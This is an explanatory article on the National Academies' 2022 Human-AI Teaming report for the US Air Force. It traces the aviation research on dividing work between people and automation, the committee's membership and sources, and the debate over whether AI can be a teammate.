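# Human-AI Teaming: The National Academies' 2022 Report for the US Air Force

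## The Air Force's request and the committee's answer

Human-AI teaming is the study and design of teams in which one or more people and one or more AI systems depend on each other and must coordinate to complete a task. In 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine what research would help such teams work in military command and control, which means directing forces during an operation. In response, a committee of 11 researchers wrote the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which reviews the existing research and sets out 57 objectives for the next 15 years.

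The National Academies are private bodies that advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine. An act of Congress, signed by Abraham Lincoln, established the oldest of them in 1863. For some questions they appoint a committee of experts to write a consensus study report. According to the front matter, such a report contains the findings the committee agreed on and represents the institution's position, while workshop proceedings represent only the views of the people who spoke. Outside experts review a draft of each consensus report, and nine reviewed this one. Their comments remain confidential. They were not asked to endorse the conclusions and did not see the final draft before its release.

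### Why the Air Force asked

The sponsor within the laboratory was the 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people perform in Air Force systems. The money came through the Wright Brothers Institute, a nonprofit, and the wing wanted the results for its 2021 research agenda. According to the National Academies, the laboratory was particularly worried about the state of the research and whether it could support the design of systems in which people perform well when AI is part of the work. Two of the wing's scientists, Rajesh Naik and Mark Draper, explained their expectations at the committee's first meeting on June 25, 2021. The National Academies' *Agenda* (2021) lists the meeting's program.

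The Air Force made the request because the US military was changing how it plans to fight. Multi-domain operations combine actions in the air, on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace under linked command. They also include the contest over information and the electromagnetic spectrum, which radio and radar use. The services have traditionally treated these domains separately. In a hypothetical case, a strike on an air-defense radar might depend on a satellite to locate the target, an aircraft to jam the neighboring radars and a cyber unit to delay the enemy's messages, all within a few minutes. Someone has to follow all of this at once and replan when one part goes wrong.

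The military hopes that AI can help with that job. The volume of intelligence and surveillance data grows every year, and software can sort it faster than people can. Planners also want AI to automate parts of mission planning and to speed up targeting and maintenance. The committee repeats a list of seven military advantages from a 2020 study by Margarita Konaev and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. The list includes endurance and the ability to operate where an enemy limits human control. The committee also repeats the study's warning that the military will see none of these gains unless it builds robust systems and integrates them well with the people who use them.

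### The charge and the work

The statement of task asked the committee to identify gaps in knowledge, promising research opportunities, and design considerations and methods for systems that include human-AI teams. It excluded research opportunities in human-robot interaction and in the teaming of crewed with uncrewed aircraft, as when a pilot directs drones that fly alongside. The committee was to focus mainly on human effectiveness and secondarily on computer science and software. It narrowed the subject slightly further by acknowledging the ethical questions about AI but concentrating on systems that people can control effectively.

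The ban on robots and drones applied only to recommendations, and the committee still used studies of them as evidence. The report cites a meta-analysis of trust in human-robot interaction and several experiments in which one operator supervised many uncrewed vehicles. The secondary status of computer science probably mattered more, because the argument for human-AI teams depends on a judgment about what AI can and cannot do.

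The committee had nine months from May 2021 to finish its report, a schedule the Academies call a fast track. It met online. Its public workshop, on July 28–29, 2021, had 17 speakers, including six from the Department of Defense, two of whom were from the sponsoring laboratory. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who objects to calling AI a teammate, also spoke. Under the statement of task, the workshop was to be the primary source of information, but the committee seems to have relied more on the published literature. The prepublication copy, National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), lists about 513 references.

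### Automation, autonomy and AI

The committee defines automation as technology that performs tasks without continuous input from an operator. This includes fixed mechanisms and software that follows programmed rules. The committee also quotes an older definition by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who described automation as a machine carrying out a function that a person used to perform. Under that definition, what counts as automation changes over time.

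Autonomous systems can also respond to situations that their designers neither programmed for nor anticipated, and they can make decisions in place of a person. A partially autonomous system still needs human actions or inputs for parts of the task.

In the chapter on models of teams, the committee uses "autonomy" in a second sense, as a matter of degree that applies to both people and machines. It asks from whom an agent is autonomous and for which action. A spacecraft that puts itself into "safe mode" when it detects certain conditions has high autonomy for that action, even without AI. A person who may act only on an order has low autonomy. This sense is easier to work with than the first, which requires a system to cope with situations outside its design. The committee doubts that AI can do that in most cases.

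The National Academies define AI broadly in the report's glossary, as systems that seek to provide intellectual processes characteristic of people, such as reasoning, generalizing and learning from experience. Qualifying techniques range from hand-written rules and logistic regression to neural networks. The body of the report uses a working definition of AI as "a form of highly capable automation directed at highly perceptual and cognitive tasks."

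That working definition matters because, if AI is a kind of automation, some 40 years of research on people and automated systems apply to it. The committee says that many of its findings come from this older research, and that it added further objectives where AI, and machine learning in particular, raises new problems. Applying the older research seems reasonable for software that marks possible targets on a screen, but less clearly so for a system that can discuss its reasons with the person who is supposed to supervise it.

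### The argument for teams

The committee judged that AI will remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future because it is brittle, has limited perception and hidden biases, and lacks a causal model. War produces novel situations, and an adversary may try to exploit these weaknesses. People will therefore have to perform substantial parts of some tasks themselves and manage the AI carefully in the rest.

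People manage automation badly and often misunderstand how it works. When it runs well, they get bored or turn to other tasks, and then face a sudden increase in work when something goes wrong. People who monitor a task instead of doing it are slower to notice and understand faults, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Wrong automated recommendations make the people overseeing the system more likely to make the same errors. Their manual skills also fade with disuse, and newcomers who only supervise may never acquire them. The committee expects these problems to continue with more capable AI.

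The report concludes that designers should treat the person and the AI system as a team that draws on the abilities of both and compensates for the weaknesses of each. The human should generally have authority over the AI, for ethical and practical reasons.

The premise about monitoring is the stronger of the two, because decades of experiments support it. The premise about novel situations is an undated forecast from a committee whose charge put computer science second, and progress in AI could overturn it. Such progress would not necessarily solve the monitoring problem. Mica Endsley, the committee's chair, had argued in 2017 that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know when they must take over. An AI system that rarely failed could therefore leave its supervisor less prepared for the failures that remained.

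An air force could accept both premises and still confine AI to narrow jobs in which a failure would do little harm. The committee therefore needs further reasons for preferring the team as a design idea.

The committee also rejects the assumption that a human-AI team will automatically do better than a person or an AI system alone. In its judgment, that will not happen unless people can:

1. understand and predict the AI system's behavior;
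2. develop an appropriate level of trust in it;
3. make accurate decisions using its input;
4. exert control over it in a timely and appropriate way.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A team could meet all four and still perform worse than its better member would alone, for instance when the person has nothing useful to add. The conditions also organize much of the report. The committee discusses the first under situation awareness (perceiving what matters, understanding it and projecting what will happen next) and under transparency and explainability. It covers the other three in separate chapters on trust, bias and interaction.

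The list includes no measure of how much understanding or control is enough. The committee concedes that existing work on human-AI teams has not yet quantified the relative importance of the factors involved. In 2019, a NATO working group produced a similar list on what it called meaningful human control. That list requires that the person have freedom of choice, which the committee's four conditions do not state. An operator who understands an AI system perfectly but has orders to follow its advice would not meet this requirement.

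### Whose research the report rests on

The figure that connects the chapters adapts a model of human oversight that Endsley published in 2017. She is a former chief scientist of the Air Force and president of the company SA Technologies, and is known for her research on situation awareness. The other committee members are also known for research in their own subjects. The table lists each member's field, as described in the biographies in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Research Topics for the 711th Human Performance Wing*, and the number of their works in the reference list of the prepublication copy. A work by several members counts once for each of them.

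| Member | Field | Works in the reference list |
|---|---|---|
| Mica Endsley (chair) | Situation awareness and automation | 34 |
| Nancy Cooke | Team cognition | 19 |
| Cleotilde Gonzalez | Decisions from experience | 14 |
| John Lee | Trust in automation | 11 |
| Nathan McNeese | Human-AI teaming | 11 |
| Mary Cummings | Human supervisory control | 9 |
| Christopher Miller | Human-automation interaction | 9 |
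| Emilie Roth | Cognitive engineering | 6 |
| Barrett Caldwell | Information sharing and use | 5 |
| Erin Chiou | Trust and accountability with automation | 5 |
| William Rouse | Modeling of complex public-private systems | 3 |

Committee members wrote or co-wrote 116 of the roughly 513 works in the reference list, or about 23 percent. That share understates their influence, because much of the report's vocabulary also comes from their papers. The National Academies glossary takes its definition of situation awareness from Endsley, trust from Lee and Katrina See, cooperation from Chiou and Lee, and mental model (a person's lasting understanding of how a system works) from Rouse and Nancy Morris. Even the definition of a human-AI team comes from a 2007 paper that Caldwell co-wrote. Stephen Fiore, another co-author of that paper, was one of the report's nine reviewers. Eight of the nine have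 work in the reference list, and one of them, Jamie Gorman, spoke at the workshop and wrote seven of the listed papers with Cooke.

Some members also had a practical stake in the research agenda. Miller co-created Playbook, a method in which an operator directs automation by choosing from preset but adaptable plays, and one of the 57 objectives calls for extending it to human-AI teams. He also co-owns a company that does research on human-systems integration (engineering that treats users' abilities and limits as design requirements from the start). The Department of Defense was the main funder of Cooke's work, and Gonzalez had current projects funded with Army research money. Endsley and Roth also belonged to the Academies' Board on Human-Systems Integration, the standing board behind the study.

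The Air Force had asked for specialists, and a committee without these people would have known less about the subject. More than three quarters of the references are by others. But the agreement of 11 experts is weaker evidence when they share a framework that several of them built, although this doesn't make their findings wrong. Their consensus that situation awareness matters, for example, is not 11 independent confirmations of Endsley's theory. A group with the same training can also share the same gaps. The biographies mention explainable AI and computational models of decision making, but they describe nobody whose main work was building machine-learning systems, the expertise most needed for the forecast about AI.

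The committee makes it fairly easy to tell its opinions from its evidence. It introduces both its forecast about AI and its four conditions for an effective team with the words "in the committee's judgment". It supports its account of how people fail as monitors by citing individual studies, many from aviation and many by researchers outside the committee.

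## Dividing work between people and automation: the aviation research behind the report

Anyone who automates part of a job has to decide which tasks to give the machine and which to leave to people. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this function allocation. Committees of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academies, have advised on it in aviation since 1951. The first committee compared what people and machines do well. Later researchers divided each task into stages and asked how much of each stage to automate. By 2022, researchers were also asking who may change the division of tasks during the work.

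### Fitts and the comparison of abilities

In 1950 the board that planned US air navigation equipment commissioned a study of the people who would use it. Ten psychologists wrote the report, and Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited it. Fitts had earlier led military research on cockpits in which pilots confused the controls for the landing gear and the flaps, as Eddins recounts in *Creating Synthetic Teammates* (2017). He did that work at Wright-Patterson, the Ohio base that now houses the laboratory that requested the 2022 report.

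Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, described four roles that people might have in a future system:

1. Machines control all the traffic, and people only build and maintain them.
2. Machines control the traffic, and people monitor them and take over in an emergency.
3. Machines do most of the work, and people perform certain critical functions that need judgment or planning.
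4. People control the traffic with the help of better computers, displays and communication links.

To help planners choose, the group compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly |
| Perceiving patterns | Applying great force smoothly |
| Improvising | Doing routine, repetitive work |
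| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Reasoning inductively | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| Exercising judgment | Doing many things at once |

The group warned that it could not foresee what machines people would build, and it described some of its statements as little better than informed opinion. Parts of the list are now out of date. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, or draw general principles from particular cases. Machine learning now does a version of this, and it has also narrowed the human lead in perceiving patterns. The claim about improvisation has lasted longer, and the 2022 committee made much the same claim when it predicted that AI would cope badly with novel situations.

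Researchers remember the report mainly for this list, which they nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". The report also gave advice on monitoring. Fitts and colleagues cited experiments by Norman Mackworth as evidence that people become bored and inattentive during long periods of inactivity, and sometimes fall asleep. They concluded that a person's tasks should be active and intrinsically interesting, and that as a rule "machines should monitor men". For example, equipment should make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The railroads had long worked this way, with people keeping the trains moving and mostly automatic machinery guarding against collisions.

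Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee responsible for the study, wrote in his foreword that readers might question this view and that experiments could settle it. The group itself noted that people already monitored electrical substations, and proposed testing the idea with surveys of power plants and military lookout posts.

The list and the advice on monitoring can conflict. A designer who follows only the list gives each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. As machines improve, the person is left with fewer tasks, usually including watching the machine. The report contains no rule for when to leave a task with a person just to keep them alert.

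### Wiener, Curry and Bainbridge on what remains for people

In "Flight-deck automation: promises and problems" (1980), Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry argued that engineers could by then automate most cockpit functions, so the question was whether they should. They also distinguished automating control from automating monitoring. An autopilot automates control, while an alarm that sounds when the pilot strays from the planned altitude automates monitoring. Designers can automate either without the other. A pilot can fly by hand while a computer checks for mistakes, as Fitts's group had recommended, or the computer can fly while the pilot monitors it.

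Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which drew largely on industrial process control, explains why the second arrangement causes trouble. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable and inefficient.
2. Designers also make mistakes, and these mistakes become a major source of problems in operation.
3. Designers cannot automate everything, so the operator gets whatever they could not work out how to automate. Nobody designed these leftover tasks to form a sensible job.
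4. The operator must also check that the automation works and take over when it fails. A takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, so it demands more than ordinary skill from someone who has had less than ordinary practice.
5. If the computer has the job because it decides faster or better than a person, the person cannot properly check its decisions as it makes them.

The National Academies committee includes the ironies among the findings it considers relevant to AI.

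Bainbridge's argument applies whenever a machine sometimes fails and a person serves as the backup, even if the machine is no worse than people at any particular task. Designers can avoid the problem when the machine can fail safely by itself. For example, an elevator that stops when it detects a fault doesn't need a skilled operator on board. An aircraft cannot stop in midair, and most military operations cannot stop partway through, so safe failure is harder to design for them.

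The Academies had already told the Air Force a version of this. The National Research Council's *Basic Research in Information Science and Technology for Air Force Needs* (2006) describes a "paradox of automation", in which people have to do more work to understand both the automation and the task as designers add more automation to help them. This paradox concerns everyday workload, whereas Bainbridge was mostly concerned with what happens when the system fails.

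### Ten levels and four stages

Fitts's four roles describe whole systems. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank offered a finer scale in a 1978 report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles, with ten levels of automation based on how much of a decision the computer takes over. The table below paraphrases a later version by Sheridan from the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997).

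The right-hand column applies it to a hypothetical case. Two airliners at 35,000 feet are flying on crossing routes and will pass too close to each other in six minutes. Someone has to turn one of them or change its altitude.

| Level | What the computer does | The two airliners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The controller works out a solution alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every turn, climb and descent that would work |
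| 3 | Narrows the list | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The computer recommends that one airliner descend |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The instruction goes out when the controller accepts it |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The instruction goes out after 30 seconds unless the controller cancels it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The controller sees a notice afterward |
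| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The controller has to look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees fit | The controller may or may not find out |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The controller has no part in it |

The biggest change comes between levels 5 and 6. If a distracted controller does nothing, the airliners stay on course toward each other at level 5, but at level 6 the computer's solution takes effect, whether it is good or bad. From level 7 on, the controller cannot stop the instruction before it goes out.

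The right level depends on the job. The National Research Council's 1997 report suggests that most people would want a washing machine at level 7 or higher and a babysitting robot at level 2 or 1.

These levels describe a decision, but the controller's work starts before the decision and continues after it. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) therefore adds a scale for acquiring and integrating information and another for carrying out the action. Two years later Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a model that divided the information stage in two, making four stages in all. Wickens had chaired the National Research Council panel that wrote the 1998 report, and Parasuraman was one of its editors. In the four-stage model, a plausible system for the two airliners would look like this:

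1. **Information acquisition.** Radar tracks all the aircraft in the area, and the computer highlights these two. Automation is high.
2. **Information analysis.** The computer projects both flight paths and calculates when the airliners will be closest. Automation is high.
3. **Decision selection.** The computer recommends a descent, but the controller may choose something else. This is level 4 on the older scale.
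4. **Action implementation.** The controller gives the instruction by radio, so this stage is manual. Sending it over a data link with one keystroke would automate it.

On the ten-level scale, the system would count as level 4, which makes the controller seem firmly in charge. The four-stage description shows how much the controller depends on the computer to notice the conflict. If the software misses it, no recommendation appears, and a controller who has stopped scanning the radar may miss it too.

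### The limits that the air traffic panel proposed

The Federal Aviation Administration had asked for the panel's advice. According to the National Research Council, the panel examined the existing air traffic control system in its first phase and future automation in its second. Airlines wanted more flights in the same airspace, and the panel worried that automation might sideline controllers until the equipment failed.

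The panel recommended what it called human-centered automation, in which designers choose what to automate by looking at where people need help and where they do well, rather than using a technology because it is available. Controllers are weak at noticing rare, unexpected events and at projecting several flight paths forward in time, but good at creative problem solving and at negotiating with pilots and other controllers. The panel made this comparison to find out what would help the person who kept a task, whereas Fitts's group had made a similar one to decide whether a person or a machine should do it.

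In its 1998 National Research Council report, the panel recommended high levels of automation for gathering, integrating and presenting information. It said the limit on automating decisions should depend on their uncertainty and risk. A computer can hand an aircraft over from one controller to another because the consequences are predictable and the risk is low. The outcome of an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. The panel said that for tasks like this, automation should at most suggest a preferred option.

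The panel then slightly weakened this rule by listing safeguards for automation "at or above this level", including ones against lost vigilance and fading skills. The rule also requires someone to judge a task's risk in advance. That is fairly easy for a handover between controllers but harder in a military operation, where the same routine order might be harmless or disastrous depending on the situation.

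The panel's analysis of recovery from failures is the part of its report most useful for human-AI teaming. Safety after a failure depends on how far the time available exceeds the time a person needs to respond. Automation can reduce this margin by leaving controllers less aware of the traffic and out of practice, so they take longer to respond, and by packing aircraft more tightly, which gives them less time. Suppose a controller has 120 seconds to resolve a conflict and needs 40, which leaves a margin of 80. If denser traffic cuts the available time to 80 seconds and the controller now needs 60, the margin falls to 20, even if the automation fails less often than the old equipment did.

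The panel warned policymakers that a model based on the median response time can give very different results from one based on the slowest. It also recommended that recovery from a failure not depend on skills that are likely to fade. This responds directly to Bainbridge, but it is hard to achieve because people are kept in the system partly for their creative problem solving.

### What the 2022 committee cited

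The 2022 report's reference list includes Fitts's report, the 1978 scale, Wiener and Curry, Bainbridge and the four-stage model. It omits both of the air traffic panel's reports, although it includes three National Research Council reports on other subjects. The panel's ideas probably reached the committee through papers by panel members, especially Wickens and Parasuraman. The panel and the committee reached similar conclusions about what to automate, but they drew largely on the same research.

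The list also omits the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), which NASA commissioned. The 2014 report proposed eight research projects and gave priority to four: the behavior of adaptive and nondeterministic systems, operation without continuous human oversight, modeling and simulation, and ways to verify and certify such systems. The roles of people and machines were among the other four. The 2014 and 2022 agendas overlap, but the earlier one gives more weight to proving that a system is safe when nobody is constantly watching it.

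A more direct source is *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, a post Endsley held at the time. The National Academies committee's chapter on interaction cites *Autonomous Horizons* for flexible autonomy, in which the level of automation can change during the work, and for granularity of control, which is how specific a person's instructions must be. The chapter's main diagram comes from a 1996 publication by Endsley. The chapter therefore partly returned to the Air Force a framework from its own former chief scientist, and added a review of the evidence and nine research objectives.

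The committee's advice on what to automate differs by stage. AI that helps people understand a situation, especially by combining large and varied datasets, is the most useful and the least likely to cause the out-of-the-loop problem. AI that recommends decisions may help if people can easily see the basis for its recommendations. AI that completes an entire function, from gathering data to acting on it, is the riskiest. The committee accepts that a system may sometimes have to act by itself, as in cybersecurity, where people are too slow.

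### Playbook control

Even at a fixed level of automation, a person can direct a system in great detail or hardly any. The National Academies committee describes four kinds of control. Suppose an operator has three drones and needs to search a valley for a missing vehicle:

- Under manual control, the operator steers each drone.
- Under programmable control, the operator enters the waypoints, altitudes and camera settings in advance.
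- Under Playbook control, the operator selects a "search area" play, marks the valley on a map and perhaps forbids flights over a village. The software works out the rest.
- Under goal-based control, the operator only tells the system to find the vehicle.

Programmable control takes a lot of work because the operator must set up the system again for different conditions. A play, which is a template for behavior known to achieve a certain goal, reduces that work. It breaks the task into parts but leaves some choices open, which the operator can make when delegating the task or leave to the software. Plays also give people and machines a shared vocabulary and give the operator something to compare the results with afterward.

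The committee cites five studies as evidence that plays reduce workload or work well when one person supervises several vehicles. One found benefits in unpredictable conditions, and another found them even in conditions for which the plays were not designed. Christopher Miller, the committee member who co-created Playbook, was an author of both. Mark Draper, one of the scientists who briefed the committee for the sponsor, was an author of two others. Only the fifth, by Lisa Fern and Jay Shively, had no author who served on the committee or briefed it for the sponsor. The inventors of a new method are usually the first to test it, but more outside tests would strengthen the evidence.

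The National Academies committee also warns that an operator who can start a task with a few clicks can line up many tasks at once, and may then know less about each of them and fail to see when one needs attention. In 2022, researchers did not yet know how plays affect operators' awareness, and nobody had combined plays with deep learning.

The committee expected AI systems to need much less specific instructions than older automation. This has proved true of language-model agents, which can work over many steps toward a goal that the user states in a single sentence. But that sentence usually leaves out the limits and intermediate steps that a play makes explicit, so the user has less to check the agent's work against.

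### Who should change the level

Under flexible autonomy, a task can move up or down the scale as conditions change. The dispute is over who should trigger the move. In adaptive automation, the system triggers it, for example after a set time or a critical event, or when a person's performance or physiological signals suggest overload. In adaptable automation, the person triggers it.

The National Academies committee's example of adaptive automation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on Air Force fighters, which takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The committee credits the system with saving several lives but notes that it may also make pilots complacent. The system is a good example of what Fitts's group had recommended, since it monitors for fatal mistakes while the pilot flies.

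The argument for adaptable automation is that people who choose a change can anticipate it and prepare. According to work the committee cites, this can increase trust, awareness and acceptance. Gloria Calhoun, who worked with Draper on play-based control, reviewed studies comparing the two approaches and found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, task performance and users' preferences, but she cautioned that there were few such studies.

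The argument against having people adjust the automation themselves is that they may be too busy to do so when they most need help, and that managing the automation is itself a task. Miller and colleagues recommended a mix of the two approaches in 2005, and the committee asked for more research.

Much of the disagreement seems to disappear once one considers how much time a person has to act. A pilot seconds from the ground may be disoriented or unconscious, so a system that waits for permission would be useless. A planner with an hour to assign aircraft to missions can decide how much to delegate, and would have good reason to resent software that took over without the planner's consent. The hard cases are in between, where a person has time to act but may not realize they need to.

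Draper described a mixture of this kind to Eddins in 2017. Airmen would give a system more freedom as they came to trust it and "tighten the leash" when their trust fell. The machine would watch for signs of fatigue or error and suggest another course of action, so it could prompt the airmen to change the level of automation.

Flexible autonomy can also create confusion between a person and a machine about who is in charge. If each leaves a task to the other, nobody does it, and if both act, they may work against each other. The 1998 National Research Council panel on air traffic control raised a similar objection when some planners wanted to let pilots, airline dispatchers and controllers share authority over flight paths and shift it among themselves. The panel recommended keeping authority on the ground. The 2022 committee asks for research on when transitions should happen, who should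 activate them and how. It also asks about people who must manage several AI systems at different levels of autonomy, and who would have to remember which systems wait for approval.

European planners lean toward letting people choose what to automate. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* for modernizing European air traffic management defines levels of automation by the person's role. The person first makes all decisions with better information, then evaluates and improves the computer's solution, and finally becomes a supervisor who decides which situations to leave to the automation.

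### Whether levels mislead designers

Some researchers think designers should stop using levels of automation. The National Academies committee cites three critiques, by Sidney Dekker and David Woods in 2002, the Pentagon's Defense Science Board in 2012, and Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues in 2013. According to the committee, the critics object that scales of automation levels lack a scientific basis and are not useful, and that using them means assuming a fixed division of work and treating people and machines as interchangeable.

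The last objection is the most fundamental. In practice, moving a task from a person to a machine creates new work, though a scale implies that a designer can do this and leave everything else unchanged. The controller in the example no longer has to find a way to separate the two airliners, but must now judge the computer's suggestion, notice when the computer has missed something and know what it has already sent, none of which appears on the scale.

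A level also leaves out details that can decide whether a design works. Level 6 covers both a 30-second veto period and a three-second one, which may be too short for a person to read the message. A level doesn't always show whether a person can overrule the machine, either. Software on the Airbus A320 keeps the aircraft within safe flight limits, and the National Research Council's 1997 report notes that pilots can override it only by turning off certain flight control computers. On the MD-11 and the Boeing 777, the crew can exceed similar limits.

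In 2018 David Kaber and Endsley defended the levels in separate articles. They argued that a scale gives the vague word "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and lets researchers measure how different designs affect workload, awareness and performance. They also pointed out that levels can change during a task, and that designers of automated systems have to decide how to share control with or without a scale.

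These replies answer the charge that levels are fixed well. The experiments also show that levels are useful for research, because the effects of automation vary with the part of the task that is automated. But the replies do less to answer the objection about new work, because a scale can specify who makes the decision without specifying what the person and the automation need to know about each other.

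A compromise is to keep the levels but assign them separately to each stage. *Designing by Degree*, a conference paper about an uncrewed naval vessel, compares two designs that apply one kind of delegation throughout with a third that mixes levels across the stages of a decision. It reports that experts in the field found the mixed design the most realistic. This supports the four-stage model, although it is evidence of experts' preferences, not of how well crews would perform.

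The National Academies committee writes that Kaber and Endsley refuted the critics. That claim is too strong, particularly since Endsley chaired the committee. Later in the same chapter, the committee says designers lack methods for analyzing in detail how people and machines interact. It recommends work by Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who map how the two depend on and could support each other. One of the articles it cites for this work is subtitled "From levels of automation to interdependencies", and Bradshaw, one of the critics, co-wrote it.

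Two other committee members had also expressed reservations. Miller published an article in 2018 on what is lost "in (even good) levels-of-automation schemes", and Emilie Roth co-wrote one the same year called "Beyond levels of automation". The committee cites both and uses Miller's to support its call for a more detailed understanding of how people and AI systems can share a task.

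## What makes people and an AI system a team

A level of automation describes how much of a job the machine does. Calling the people and the machine a team also implies that they depend on each other while they work. The National Academies committee takes its definition from a 1992 paper by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, which describes a team as an interdependent group of members, each with specific roles and responsibilities, who come together to pursue a particular goal. This definition doesn't require the members to be human. In the committee's view, an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role, works interdependently with the other members and has some autonomy in that role.

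Interdependence, the hardest of these terms to define, means roughly that what each member does must depend on what the others do. The committee adds that a team's performance is more than the sum of its members' individual performances. For example, four fast sprinters can still lose a relay if they fumble the baton.

Researchers also separate taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is the job itself, such as flying an aircraft or plotting its course. Teamwork is what members need to know and do to work together, including knowing who is responsible for what, who needs which information and when, and who makes the final decision.

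Software can be good at taskwork but bad at teamwork. Mustafa Demir and two future committee members, Nathan McNeese and Nancy Cooke, studied crews of two people and a software agent controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The agent could exchange messages with the people in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what they needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. The people then began working the way the agent did, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

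### Four test cases

In one of the National Academies committee's examples, an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a rifle, but the rifle is not a teammate because it has no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding with the soldier. This case is easy because a rifle does nothing by itself. A hypothetical sight that holds back the shot until the barrel lines up with the target would be harder to classify. It has a role and a little autonomy, and it changes how the soldier shoots, yet most people would still call it a tool. The definition doesn't specify how much autonomy or interdependence is enough to make a system a teammate.

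The committee does not count people as a team if they report separately to one officer and receive separate orders, because they work independently of one another. This is true even if each has a role and they all serve the same mission. Many AI systems fit this pattern. The software sends a recommendation, and a person reads it and decides. If the software never adjusts to what anyone else is doing, it is much like one of the people reporting to the officer.

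The other two cases come from the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where people from military and police agencies worked with search dogs and drones. The committee draws on an analysis by the roboticist Robin Murphy to argue that a team member's function matters more than its resemblance to a person. A dog doesn't have to search the way a person would or use the same cues. It meets the definition fairly easily because it has its own role, chooses its own path within limits, and works with a handler who responds to its behavior.

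It is less clear that the drone was a team member. People had to process its data by hand after the flight, and if a person also steered it, it had little more autonomy than the rifle. Such a drone would be better described as part of the team's equipment, although the committee treats the whole operation as support for the team metaphor.

### Whether a team needs shared intent

In a 2023 review of the National Academies report, Ryan Quandt of Claremont Graduate University objected that the committee describes team members by their function (what they do, know and contribute) and never defines interdependence. He gives the counterexample of a person who sits at a station and follows instructions without knowing that the work serves a goal or that anyone else is involved. This person has a role and contributes to the goal but is not part of a team. Quandt thinks that describing members by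 function may miss shared intent, coordination and relative autonomy.

The counterexample shows that roles and a goal are not enough to define a team. But the committee also requires coordination and shared mental models, and the person at the station would meet neither requirement. Its definition still leaves out shared intent, and another of Quandt's examples shows why that is useful. Ground troops have to secure a position, but pilots must first destroy a target. If the enemy has already abandoned the target, both tasks change. A pilot or AI system that knew only its own task might attack anyway.

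Quandt's own standard requires each member to be aware of its task, aware that its teammate is aware of theirs, aware that the teammate knows this, and so on without end. A search dog would presumably not meet this standard. It also probably searches for a reward rather than to save lives.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, offer a more workable version. They studied relay races, driving in traffic and high school football coaching, and concluded that in joint activity the parties must intend to work together and their work must be interdependent. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms, for example, are not performing a duet. The parties express their intention through a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to support coordination and repair misunderstandings.

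In their main example, Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. Because Alice has agreed to this, she slows down and avoids shortcuts that would be hard to follow. Each must tell the other before dropping out. If Bob isn't sure that she agreed, he may decide after a few turns down side streets that she is lost, and he may stop following her without saying so. Alice would then have to circle back and look for him.

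This makes shared intent easier to test in a machine. An engineer can check whether a system announces that it is giving up on a task, or slows down when its partner falls behind, without deciding whether software has intentions. It is harder to tell whether an AI system shares its team's goals, and the committee acknowledges that the meaning of goal alignment is unclear. Klein and colleagues don't require a common goal. For example, drivers on a highway coordinate well enough with strangers when each only wants to get home safely.

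### The case against the word "teammate"

Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should not aim for teammates at all. He presented his view to the committee's workshop in slides titled *Human-Centered AI* (2021), and had set it out earlier that year in an essay of the same name in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machines lack emotions, curiosity and common sense, so designers cannot deliver the perfect teammate that the word suggests. The word therefore misleads users.
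2. Misled users expect too much of the system and end up disappointed.
3. Only people are legally and morally responsible for what happens, so they have to be able to anticipate and control what the machine does. Presenting the machine as a partner blurs this.
4. Other metaphors convey the same helpfulness without these costs.

Shneiderman suggests "supertools" (such as a digital camera or a financial trader's terminal), "tele-bots" (such as a robot that a surgeon guides from a console) and "active appliances" (such as dishwashers and pacemakers). He also rejects the assumption, built into the ten-level scale, that more automation means less human control, and plots the two as separate dimensions. A modern camera contains a lot of AI, but the photographer still gets the picture they want.

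Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass had raised similar doubts in 2007. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that people may therefore find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. Their argument supports Shneiderman's first two premises, but they based it on research on human teams and did not test robots in use.

Klein's group gives Shneiderman less support. An extract from his book, published as *Hitting the Books*, cites the group's ten challenges for machine teammates, which include being predictable, controllable and able to negotiate about goals. The group intended the list to stimulate research as well as to warn designers, so it suggests that machines are not yet good teammates, a weaker claim than Shneiderman's.

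### How well the committee answers it

The National Academies committee largely agrees that AI systems fell well short of being effective teammates, but it sees value in stating the criteria and trying to build systems that meet them. That is a reasonable answer for an engineer who needs a target, but it does not help a user who has to work with the present system and has been told that it is a teammate.

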